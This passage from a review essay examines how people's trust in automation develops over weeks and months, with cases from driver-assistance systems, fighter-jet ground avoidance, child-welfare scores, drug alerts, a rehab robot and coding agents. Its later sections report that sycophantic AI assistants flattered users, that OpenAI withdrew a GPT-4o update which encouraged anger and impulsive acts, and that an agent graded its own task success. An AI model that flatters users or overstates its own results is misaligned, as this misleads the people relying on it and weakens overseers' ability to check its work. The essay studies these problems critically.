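| Lower knowledge, high confidence | 12 | 70.6% to 67.0% | 71.3% to 89.8% |
| Lower knowledge, lower confidence | 7 | 62.8% to 51.6% | 62.2% to 71.1% |

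The two confident groups began only a few points apart on both measures. Six months later, both were very sure of their answers, but one group got about nine in ten answers right and the other two in three. Growing confidence therefore did not reliably show whether a driver had learned anything.

Some of the decline in the two weaker groups may be an artefact of how the researchers grouped the drivers. They used the final scores, so anyone who did unusually badly on the last test was more likely to be placed in a weaker group and appear to have got worse. This effect would not explain why 12 of the 37 drivers ended the study both confident and wrong about a third of the questions.

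Carney and colleagues can't say why some drivers learned and others did not. People who use cruise control in heavy traffic probably meet more of its limits, but they may have been more curious about it to begin with.

At the end, 27 of the owners drove in a simulator through situations that the cruise control could not handle, such as a slow motorcycle that it did not respond to. Their knowledge scores did not predict how quickly they braked or steered. When the researchers added two groups from an earlier study, one with a strong understanding of the system and one with a weak one, higher scores were associated with faster reactions. But the researchers had selected and trained those groups to differ, so the training may account for part of that link. After six months with the car, the owners knew more about the system than the weak group but less than the strong group, which had received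 a short, thorough introduction. The researchers did not test the owners in the simulator at the start, so there is no evidence on whether owning the car made their reactions faster.

### Learning from a failure without losing trust

Researchers can use a simulator to stage a failure that an owner may not meet for months. In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) had 26 people, some of whom already used adaptive cruise control, drive once with the system and once without it. On both drives they came upon a stationary vehicle in their lane. The risk of a collision was higher with the system on, for both users and non-users.

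After the failure, participants had a more accurate mental model of the system, but their trust in it had not changed. Trust also had no detectable effect on how they reacted to the stationary vehicle. Among the experienced users, the safety margin was strongly related to how they expected the system to behave in that situation.

This study was not longitudinal, and it bears on long-term use only because some participants had used the system before. Those participants may have differed from the others in ways other than experience. With 26 people, the researchers could also have missed a modest fall in trust.

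Still, unchanged trust might be sensible. A driver who learns that the car won't stop for a stationary vehicle can brake for stationary vehicles and rely on the system as before on an open road. Lee and See call this functional specificity, and an overall trust rating cannot capture it. Beggiato's road drivers forgot some of the system's limits and Bianchi Piccinini's drivers learned some, but trust ratings did not reflect the change in either study.

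### Learning the timing of the reminders

Partial automation controls both steering and speed, but the driver is still supposed to watch the road. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, has studied what drivers do over their first month with it. In an early trial, ten people had adaptive cruise control alone and ten also had lane centring. According to CleanTechnica's *IIHS: Attention Slips As Drivers Get Used To Level 2 Automation* (2020), both groups watched the road equally well at first, but attention slipped as people got used to lane centring.

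IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes two later studies with the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In one, 29 people drove a Volvo for four weeks. The car received two software updates during the study, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups by software version. All three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with the automation on than off. The first two groups did so more in the second half of the month than in the first. The third group showed no increase, but its drivers were distracted more than 30 per cent of the time throughout.

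These drivers neglected the road in real traffic, and two of the groups did so more as they used the automation more. Because the researchers compared the same people with and without the automation, general carelessness can't explain the difference. But people may also switch the system on when the road is easy or when they want to pick up a phone, which could explain some of it.

The other study shows more precisely what drivers learn. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, observed 14 people new to partial automation as they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. If the car's Autopilot system detected no turning force on the steering wheel, it flashed a reminder. If the driver didn't respond, the warnings grew more insistent, and eventually the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. In a little over 12,000 miles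 on Autopilot, the drivers set off 3,858 reminders, about one every three miles, of which only 72 escalated.

Between the first week and the fourth, first reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26 per cent and escalations fell by 64 per cent. Video showed that, around the reminders, drivers spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things as the month went on. They also took their hands off the wheel again sooner after an alert stopped. They had learned how long they could ignore the road before the car alerted them, and that nudging the wheel gave them more time. A company that tracked only escalations would probably misread the fall as a sign that drivers were becoming more attentive.

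These drivers formed a fairly accurate mental model of the reminder, but the reminder gave them no information about when the steering might fail. Mueller and colleagues find the result somewhat encouraging, since people who adapt so readily to a weak safeguard should also adapt to a stronger one.

A count of first reminders is a poor measure of inattention on its own, because about half of them came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to detect. The sample was small, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. The video analysis that Mueller and colleagues describe covered only the reminders and the ten seconds before and after each one, so it doesn't show how attentive drivers were for the rest of the trip.

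It's harder to say whether the drivers relied on Autopilot too much. A glance at a phone on an empty, straight road may be harmless, and IIHS acknowledges that the effect on safety is hard to measure. Without a record of when the driver needed to intervene, researchers can see reliance increasing but can't count how many of the car's mistakes drivers would have failed to correct as a result.

### Pilots whose safety system rarely acts

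The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, briefly takes control of a fighter aircraft when it detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The US Air Force brought it into service in September 2014. *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) describes plans for a four-year field study of how pilots' trust in the system develops, with visits to bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea.

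*Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model* tests whether F-16 pilots' use of the system depends on how useful and easy to use they find it. It draws on a survey of 142 active-duty pilots, taken shortly after the system arrived. Only about 12 per cent of them, or roughly 17 pilots, reported ever experiencing an activation. The rest had to judge the system by their training, its reputation and what other pilots told them.

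A pilot can learn very little about a system's reliability from one successful activation. Even the combined experience of those 17 pilots would be weak evidence. If each had seen one activation and all 17 had gone well, the record would still be compatible, by the usual 95 per cent standard, with a system that fails in about one activation out of six.

In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) report on interviews from the first year and conclude that pilots generally trusted the system appropriately. Pilots kept a healthy scepticism about it, tended to blame its faults on hardware problems, and took its record of saving lives into account. Press reports credited the system with saving its first F-16, over Syria, within five months of its introduction.

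Blaming the hardware probably protects pilots' trust, as blaming the sensor did for trust in the robot soldier in Kox's experiment. A broken part affects one aircraft, and a mechanic can replace it. If the pilots were right about the cause, they had no reason to trust the system less. If the fault was in the software, every aircraft with that version would share it, and pilots who blamed the hardware would trust the system too much. Interviews can show what pilots believe about a fault, but confirming the cause requires examining the aircraft.

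Ho and colleagues were surprised to hear that activations did not damage the system's reputation. Test pilots had considered it important to avoid needless interventions, and squadrons could easily come to ridicule a system that takes control without good reason. However, the stories that circulate are not a fair sample of what happened, because a pilot the system fails to save may not survive to be interviewed.

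Test crews work closely with a new system and keep detailed records. In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 200 hours of test flights between 2021 and 2023 to trace how trust formed, held or declined. They argue that the usual models list the factors behind trust but don't show how it changes over time. They also consider changes in the threshold of trust, not just in trust itself. In Mayer's account, people act when their trust exceeds the risk they see, so a crew might hand over control in calm weather and take it back in a storm without trusting the machine any less.

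Flight records could also help show whether pilots rely too much on Auto-GCAS, a question that interviews leave open. Pilots can't accept or reject the system's help case by case, so too much reliance would have to show in how they fly. Ho and colleagues found a possible sign of this in interviews, which suggested that a display cue that lets pilots anticipate an activation could change how they fly on operations. If pilots began to use the cue to judge how low they could safely go, the change might appear in their altitude before it appeared in their trust ratings.

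## Decision aids and robots in workplaces and care

Unlike a fighter pilot with Auto-GCAS, a planner can change the delivery schedule the software produces, and a doctor can dismiss its drug warning. The software usually records these decisions, so researchers can count acceptances and rejections over months or years. Finding out which decisions were right is harder, because people at work often reject a machine's output for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

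### Earnings estimates for gig drivers

Gig drivers, who work through apps such as Uber and DoorDash, choose their own hours but don't know in advance what an hour will pay. Chen and colleagues gave drivers a tool that estimates the pay for each hour of the week and recommends the best-paid hours within limits the driver sets. The estimates were simple averages of what drivers in the same city had earned at the same hour in August 2023. Fifty-one drivers in Los Angeles, New York, Chicago and Houston started the trial, and 33 completed seven days of use within two weeks.

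Every driver saw hourly estimates, but the tool came in four versions:

- The weekly version gave average earnings for the whole week.
- The daily version gave an average for each day.
- The range version added a low and a high figure to the weekly and hourly averages.
- The hedged version gave the same ranges but described what "a driver following this schedule" would earn on average, instead of what "you" would earn.

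Drivers rated their trust in the tool from 1 to 5 before they used it, after each day of use and at the end. They also reported earning about as much as the tool had estimated on 49 per cent of days, more on 23 per cent and less on 28 per cent.

Trust was higher on days when drivers earned at least as much as the estimate. In the study's statistical model, the difference was 0.54 points at the outset (3.70 against 3.16, p = .02) and shrank by 0.12 points a day, so a good day raised trust by 0.42 points on day 1 and by almost nothing on day 4. Three of the seven drivers interviewed said the first day or two had affected their willingness to follow the schedule for the rest of the study. Disappointed drivers may also have quit early, leaving people whose trust depended less on one day's pay.

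Chen and colleagues describe this as an effect of perceived accuracy, but they counted an estimate as accurate whenever the driver earned at least that much. By that measure, a tool that always predicted half of what a driver went on to earn would always be accurate. The result may therefore show that people trust a tool more after a pleasant surprise, which is closer to satisfaction than to calibration. However, one driver lost trust in the tool largely because he found its low estimates implausible.

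Drivers could also misjudge the estimates even when they could see their own earnings. Two of those interviewed wrongly thought that the estimates left out tips and bonuses.

### More use or better calibration

The table shows trust and reliance for each version. The last three columns are model estimates for drivers who earned less than the tool estimated, so the differences between rows matter more than the individual values.

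| Version | Trust before use | Daily trust | Daily reliance | Trust at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 3.34 | 3.16 | 0.32 | 3.59 |
| Daily | 3.63 | 3.08 | 0.60 | 3.27 |
| Range | 4.18 | 3.52 | 0.50 | 3.52 |
| Hedged range | 3.37 | 2.77 | 0.59 | 3.21 |

Ranges reliably raised trust compared with the weekly version only before anyone had used the tool (p = .03). Ranges with hedged wording did not raise it even then. The final survey used different questions, taken from Jian and colleagues' scale, so the difference between the first and last columns is not evidence that trust fell.

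Drivers with the daily or hedged version relied on the tool more than those with the weekly version (p = .04 for each), although they reported the least trust in it from day to day. Chen and colleagues suggest that these versions gave people realistic expectations, which kept them interested. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers compared six pairs of versions on each measure, so two p-values near .04 are weak support for it.

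The measure of reliance is a bigger problem. The researchers counted a driver as relying on the tool if the driver planned to use it at least as much the next day and then filled in the next day's survey. A driver who followed the schedule but skipped the survey counted as not relying on it. Far fewer people dropped out of the daily and hedged groups, so much of their higher reliance may be better retention. Six of the seven drivers interviewed came from those two groups, and three of the six said they had not relied on the recommendations much.

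The study is evidence of more continued use, but it doesn't show that the extra reliance was better calibrated or that it helped the drivers. All four versions used the same estimates, so, as with the warehouse robot's apologies, a difference between groups can't show which group relied on the tool the right amount. To find out, the researchers would need to know whether the recommended hours paid better than the hours drivers would have picked themselves. One driver reported earning 20 to 30 per cent more, but the trial had no group without the tool for comparison.

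The daily trust ratings were also weak predictors of who would keep using the tool. With trust held constant, reliance was about 21 percentage points higher after days when earnings met the estimate. An extra point of trust added only about 3 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

### Planners who overrule a correct plan

For *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025), Kahr and colleagues interviewed logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years, some since its introduction. The experts readily pointed out the system's faults, but their trust in it had grown. Kahr found a similar tolerance in experiments over much shorter periods.

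People who grow to trust a system while knowing its faults may well be right to do so. Someone who can say where a system goes wrong knows what to check, unlike the car owners in Carney's study who were confident but got a third of the answers wrong. The interviews can't show whether the trust was justified, because they record what people remember and believe, not how often the plans were right. People who disliked the system enough to change jobs would also have been harder to find.

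The experts trusted the system less when it behaved inconsistently and when its developers kept trying to improve it. Frequent changes made the system harder to understand and control. An update can make a system more accurate while making its users' knowledge of it less accurate. Suppose the bookkeeper has learned to check only photographed invoices, where she catches all 20 of her assistant's errors. An update cuts the errors to 8, but they are now among the typed invoices, which she doesn't check. The assistant's accuracy has risen from 95 to 98 per cent, but her ledger now has 8 wrong entries instead of none.

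The experts also overrode plans they knew to be correct, to protect their colleagues' well-being. In a hypothetical case, the system produces the shortest possible set of routes, but this gives one driver a fourth late finish in a week, so the planner swaps two routes and adds 15 kilometres. A researcher who applied the usual discrimination formulas to the log would count this as a mistake, because the planner rejected a correct output. But the planner may trust the system completely to find the shortest routes, and have made the swap to protect the driver's sleep.

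An override is a calibration error only if the person misjudged how well the output suited their purpose. A planner makes this error by rejecting a good route in the unfounded belief that the software ignores traffic, but not by knowingly rejecting it for a longer one. A log of acceptances and rejections would record both cases as rejections.

Asking planners why they change routes helps, but those who simply dislike the software may cite concern for colleagues because it sounds respectable. A researcher could check the stated reasons against the rosters. Planners who are concerned for colleagues should mostly change routes for drivers who have had a hard week. If they change routes just as often for well-rested drivers, they probably have another reason.

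In *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, Kahr concludes that social and ethical considerations, as well as the system's performance, affect trust and reliance. People have little reason to act on such considerations in an experiment where they earn money only for right answers.

### Wrong risk scores at a child-welfare hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see whether staff could tell a machine's good outputs from bad ones. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that helps hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. It uses administrative records to give each case a risk score from 1 to 20. It also marks some high-risk cases for mandatory investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to turn these away.

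The tool was later found to have shown wrong scores in some cases, mainly because database queries had returned zeros in place of real values. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had seen. No one could ethically have run this as an experiment, since it would have meant showing staff false scores for real children.

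| What staff saw | Share they sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| Marked as mandatory (all such cases) | 66% |
| Marked as mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15, but the correct score was higher | almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15, and the correct score was the same or lower | about 30% |

Staff were about twice as likely to investigate a case with a middling score when the fault had made that score too low, a difference that would not have appeared if they had followed the tool blindly. Among cases that the tool should have marked as mandatory, they investigated about the same share whatever score it displayed, even when the score was more than 12 points too low.

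Staff were less good at spotting scores that were too high. Below the top range of scores, overestimated cases did not stand out clearly from correctly scored ones. In the top range, staff investigated 57 per cent of the cases that the tool had wrongly marked as mandatory, compared with 66 per cent of all cases marked mandatory. If investigating a marked case counts as accepting the tool's output, these rates give a d′ of only about 0.24. The true figure is somewhat higher, because the 66 per cent includes the wrongly marked cases.

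The nature of the fault may explain why staff did better with low scores. If the tool read a family's history as zero, a worker could still find that history in the county's records, and also had the caller's account. Staff had also made these decisions for years without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well. They also point out that the tool did not explain its scores. If it had listed the values behind each score, staff might have noticed the zeros, or they might have trusted the list and stopped opening the records.

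Staff may never have noticed anything wrong with a score. They may have decided from the call and the records, and agreed more often with correct scores because those drew on the same facts. But they did not ignore the tool. Among cases whose recalculated score would have made investigation mandatory, staff investigated 58 per cent before the tool was introduced and 71 per cent afterwards, although the need for a supervisor's approval probably accounts for some of the rise.

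The recalculated scores are an imperfect standard because they estimate risk, and even a correctly calculated score can be wrong about a particular child. They also reflect some later changes to the records, such as changes to who was listed as the alleged abuser. If an investigation led someone to update a record, the recalculated score could have risen after the decision and made that decision look more perceptive than it was. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that such changes affected the scores less than the zeros did. Social workers' findings on their visits also support the staff's decisions. Among the cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15 that staff sent for investigation, social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, and to 15 per cent of the others.

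De-Arteaga and colleagues warn against treating adherence to the score as trust, because staff also had to consider how many investigators were available and whether anyone had visited the family recently. But those considerations presumably applied to cases with right and wrong scores alike, so they can't easily explain why staff treated the two differently. Comparing the two therefore gives better evidence that staff could tell right scores from wrong ones than a count of overrides does.

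The researchers pooled the decisions from August 2016 to December 2017, so the results don't show whether staff became better or worse at catching bad scores as they got used to the tool. They also had no trust or satisfaction ratings to compare with the decisions.

### Drug warnings that doctors dismiss

Hospitals have recorded rejected outputs for much longer. When a doctor prescribes a drug that a patient may be allergic to, the software displays an alert, and the doctor can cancel the prescription or override the alert. The review *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* describes a study by Topaz and colleagues of two large academic medical centres, where doctors overrode 83.3 per cent of these alerts in 2004 and 87.6 per cent in 2013.

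The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which doctors respond less to a type of alert the more they see it. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible causes. Doctors may have too much work and too many uninformative alerts to pick out the useful ones, or they may become desensitised to an alert by seeing it repeatedly. A hospital might address the overload by reducing the number of alerts, but desensitisation could persist even on a quiet ward if the same warning kept coming back.

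A rising override rate can also be a sign of learning. Doctors overrode 83.3 per cent of alerts in 2004 and 87.6 per cent in 2013, an increase of 43 in every 1,000. Suppose that only 50 of every 1,000 alerts warned of a real danger. A doctor who recognised all 50 would override the other 950, or 95 per cent. The rise would be an improvement if the additional 43 were all false alarms, but the same rise would put patients in more danger if the 43 included many of the real warnings.

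Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed how often alerts were overridden and whether the overrides were appropriate. Judging appropriateness takes more work than counting overrides, because someone has to decide whether each patient was really at risk. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how false alarms can turn overriding into a habit, which may lead doctors to miss the alerts that matter. Doctors who at first dismiss only false alarms could eventually dismiss every alert.

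The hospital figures, taken nine years apart, are long-term evidence about the institutions but not necessarily about any one doctor. Staff change over that time, and hospitals revise their alert rules and their patients' allergy records. To see whether individuals become desensitised, researchers would have to follow the same doctors and check their responses to true and false alerts separately. The figures also include no trust ratings. A doctor who overrides nine alerts in ten may distrust the software, or may trust it to be cautious and so discount its warnings.

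### A robot that marked right answers wrong

Errors by an exercise robot put patients at less risk than a doctor missing an allergy. Feingold-Polak, Barzel and Levy-Tzedek (2021), in *A robot goes to rehab*, randomly assigned 24 people recovering from a stroke to exercise with either a humanoid robot called Pepper or a computer screen. The patients practised arm movements by arranging cups, jars and keys to match a picture, and the system told them whether they had succeeded. Eighteen completed all 15 sessions, over five to seven weeks. Four had to stop when the clinic closed during the Covid-19 pandemic, and two in the computer group chose to leave.

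The sensors sometimes misread the tags on the objects, so the system told patients they were wrong when they were right. After the last session, patients still rated the system's trustworthiness at an average of 4.3 out of 5 in the robot group and 3.9 in the computer group. When asked how much its mistakes had influenced their trust, both groups averaged 2.0, where 1 meant "not at all", and one patient remarked that humans make mistakes too.

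Feingold-Polak and colleagues conclude that the failures did not affect long-term trust, but their study cannot show this. They asked about trust only once, at the end, had no group with a faultless system, and did not compare patients who met many faults with those who met few. People are also not very good at judging what has influenced them, and these patients were giving opinions on a system that had been part of their treatment for weeks.

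The researchers suggest that the faults may have done little harm because patients understood that the system was a prototype and staff fixed its problems on the spot when they could. A clinician was in the room throughout, replaced tags that kept failing and restarted the game if the system made more than two mistakes in a row. Patients may therefore have been rating the robot and the clinician together. Someone who used the same robot alone at home, with nobody to confirm that the cups were in the right order, might be less forgiving.

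Their forgiveness may also have been reasonable. A patient who has put five cups in the right order has exercised the arm, regardless of the robot's feedback. Patients who thought the system was helping their rehabilitation were much more willing to continue with it (a rank correlation of .77). Patients could have had high trust in the robot as exercise equipment and low trust in its feedback, but the questionnaire covered only whether the system as a whole was trustworthy.

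Feingold-Polak and colleagues recommend that future long-term studies set aside five minutes in each session for three key questions, to avoid exhausting the patients. If researchers asked one question about the exercise and another about the marking, they could see whether patients trusted both less after a row of cups was wrongly rejected.

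## Chatbots and coding agents over weeks and months

The exercise robot did the same job in all 15 sessions. Chatbots and coding agents (AI systems that write, run and change software largely on their own) rarely stay the same for long, because their makers keep replacing the underlying models. Suppose a company's logs show that developers check an agent's work half as often in June as in January. This could be good news, because developers may have learned when to trust the agent, or the June model may make fewer mistakes. But the rate would also fall if the more cautious developers had stopped using the agent, or if everyone had grown tired of checking.

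### Satisfaction with an assistant that agrees

An AI system is sycophantic if it agrees with or flatters users whether or not they are right. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment with 1,400 American adults, 1,364 of whom were included in the analysis. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no assistant. Each participant with an assistant had 12 conversations with it about personal matters. The researchers chose topics on which easy approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

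Participants rated the assistant after every conversation. Compared with the other two AI groups, the sycophantic group felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to act on the advice. Over the three weeks, ratings of feeling understood rose in the sycophantic group and, less steeply, in the neutral group. The other ratings stayed level or fell slightly.

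Model upgrades can't explain that rise, because all the assistants ran on one fixed version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They also kept no memory of earlier conversations, so they couldn't have adapted to each user from one session to the next. About 84 per cent of participants in the AI groups finished all 12 sessions, and dropout did not differ reliably between those groups, so it is unlikely to explain the differences between them.

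The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with its dealings with other people, at 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70 in the neutral group, although it spent no less time with them. The difference is small, and the researchers had preregistered the measure as exploratory. The comparison is with a neutral assistant, so it doesn't show whether people would have been more satisfied with no assistant.

The experiment does not measure calibration to errors. The researchers did not plant mistakes or score the advice as right or wrong, which would be hard to do for a question about ending a friendship. A stronger intention to act on the advice means greater intended reliance, but the ratings don't show whether that reliance was excessive. The sycophantic assistant's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others, which gives some reason to worry.

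In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three assistants and chose one to continue with; 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic assistant. The people who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI had already released a model with this fault. It finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later, because the model flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company's review before release didn't stop the update.

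In one stage of training, a model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring responses become more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and compared their responses with those of other users. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test specifically for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' approval. The results it looked at included thumbs-up ratings, a kind of feedback that had also helped to train the model, so the comparison was poorly suited to detecting whether the model had learned to please users.

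In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That may help if users tire of flattery. But in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people still preferred conversations with the sycophantic assistant after three weeks, so a company that measured satisfaction over that period could still favor the sycophantic model. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy directly and to let such problems block a launch. This seems the better remedy, because direct tests measure what the model does instead of how much people enjoy it.

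User feedback did help OpenAI conclude, in the two days after the launch, that something was wrong. OpenAI's mistake was to treat approval in a small test as evidence that the model behaved well.

### Trust and confidence over six months

In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) scored answers as right or wrong, which the sycophancy experiment did not do. They surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over about six months. The share who used AI daily rose from 52 to 96 per cent. On an eight-point scale, ratings of its reliability rose from 4.1 to 4.9, while ratings of how safely it handled data fell from 5.9 to 4.9. Averaging the two ratings into one trust score would have hidden both changes, because the average fell only from 5.0 to 4.9.

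The samples were small, with 21 people in the first wave, 36 in the second and 23 in the third. The respondents also changed between waves. At least 15 of the 36 people in the second wave had not answered the first survey, and at least 13 did not answer the third. The share of students grew from 43 to 61 per cent. The rise in perceived reliability might therefore reflect experience, better models or different respondents. Hümmer and colleagues ran no statistical tests and call the study exploratory.

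Each survey included four mathematical problems, which respondents could use ChatGPT to solve. Accuracy fell from 95 per cent on the easiest problem to 48 per cent on the hardest. On the hardest problem, respondents' confidence that their answer was right exceeded their accuracy by about 35 percentage points. Their confidence that they could prove it was lower, but still about 21 points above their accuracy.

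These gaps suggest that people trusted answers they could not check. But only respondents who had used ChatGPT on a problem were asked the confidence questions, while the accuracy figure is based on submitted answers and may include people who worked without ChatGPT. If so, the two figures describe different groups. The fall in accuracy is also between easy and hard problems, not between the first and last surveys, so it isn't evidence that people became worse at using AI.

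### Liking a coding tool without trusting it more

*Dear Diary* (Butler, Suh and colleagues, 2024), an older and shorter workplace trial, followed the same Microsoft engineers throughout. The researchers randomly gave some engineers who were new to GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, access to it for three weeks and asked others to do without. A third group had used Copilot before and continued to use it. Participants filled in a short daily diary and answered the same questions about AI tools before and after the trial.

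Among the newcomers with access, agreement with "I like using AI coding tools" rose from 2.72 to 3.61 out of 5, and agreement that the tools were useful rose from 2.93 to 3.51. Trust did not change reliably. Belief that the tools generate correct code rose from 2.71 to 3.00, just short of statistical significance (p = .051).

People who found the tools more trustworthy tended to be more satisfied with them (a correlation of .61). A survey on a single day would therefore have suggested that satisfaction and trust rise together, but over three weeks of use, satisfaction rose without a clear rise in trust.

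Butler and colleagues suggest that the engineers could enjoy the tool and still see the need to check its output. But the study did not record how much the engineers checked or how often the code was wrong. The final group with access also had only 35 people, too few to rule out a modest change in trust.

Of 228 eligible volunteers, 106 remained in the final analysis. Butler and colleagues excluded the quarter of people given access who said they had never used AI tools during the trial, and the quarter of those asked to abstain who had tried them. If some of those who never used Copilot avoided it because they expected to dislike it, excluding them would make the rise in liking look larger than it was. Improvements in the models are a less likely explanation for the rise over three weeks, but they greatly affect how well the results apply to today's agents, which do far more without supervision.

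### Automatic approval and interruption

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses logs to study how developers work with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, users had to approve each action by default, such as a change to a file, but they could switch to automatic approval and interrupt the agent if it went wrong.

New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent among people with about ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, which ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped. Anthropic describes the rise in automatic approval as a gradual build-up of trust, and the rise in interruptions as a sign that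 experienced users still monitor the agent.

Learned trust is a plausible reason for the rise in automatic approval, but users with many sessions may differ from those with few in other ways. The analysis includes only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that much may have wanted to run it unattended from the start. Their later sessions probably also used better models than their first ones, and Anthropic notes that some users may have been changing a default setting that didn't suit them.

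The increase in interruptions may not reflect more careful oversight. For example, a new user who approves each step by hand might refuse something in 6 turns out of 100 and interrupt in another 5. After switching to automatic approval, she would have nothing to refuse and might interrupt in 9. Her interruption rate would nearly double, but she would step in 9 times instead of 11. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, which need more guidance.

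Interrupting an agent does not necessarily mean catching an error, either. When Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to classify the reasons for interruptions, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32 per cent of cases, and the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 per cent. These figures don't show how often users let faulty work continue, so they can't measure how well users distinguish faulty work from sound work.

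Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A better agent should need fewer interventions, so the staff's reliance may have been well calibrated. However, Claude also judged which tasks had succeeded, and any failures it missed would have made the lighter supervision look more justified than it was.

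Automatic approval will be harder to interpret in future because several subscription plans now start with it switched on, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Large samples don't solve the problem of a changing mix of users. Another Anthropic analysis covered about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people. With fewer than two sessions per person on average, the data are enough to describe the users as a group but not to follow one developer's habits.

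### Twice the output and less review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records from a software company to follow 802 individual developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the product.

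| Measure | Earlier level | Latest level |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. The 246 developers who were active throughout increased their output even more, to 2.3 times, so a changed mix of developers doesn't explain the rise. The researchers' preferred estimate, which compared people who had adopted AI with colleagues in the same month, was smaller, at 1.46 times.

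Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI, and kept rising with use. The continued rise may have come from developers learning to work with the tools, but the models also improved over the same months. To separate the two effects, He and colleagues looked for jumps in output after major model releases. They found an equally large jump after an invented release date, so the method could not distinguish the effect of a better model from a general upward trend.

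The fall in human review is much clearer evidence of less checking. Of every 100 pull requests, 11 originally had no human review. Total volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level. If the figures share roughly the same starting point, those 100 became 310, of which about 99 had no human review, so the number without human review rose about ninefold.

This does not show that reviewers had come to trust AI-written code. Among changes by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review and received about 9 per cent more comments. Reviewers seem instead to have been overloaded. The number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times, and late in the study the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. The study has no trust or satisfaction ratings that could show whether reviewers' trust had changed.

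It also does not show whether the lighter checking was justified. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it drifted from 91 to 85 per cent, but they point out that it means little once review has become more lenient. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly, which is better evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Still, developers undo only the faults that someone has noticed, so less review could have left more errors in the product without raising the number of reversals. The measure would also miss code that works today but will be hard to maintain.

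### Review outside one company

The same decline appears across many organisations, though part of it comes from a changed mix of projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organisations. Pull requests with traceable AI use were less likely to get a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the data by contributor. A few people who submit many AI-assisted changes and get little review could produce this gap, even if reviewers treated AI code no differently.

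In one group of contributors, the human review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent. Among repositories that stayed active throughout, it fell only to a median of 40 per cent, so new or disappearing repositories account for some of the overall fall.

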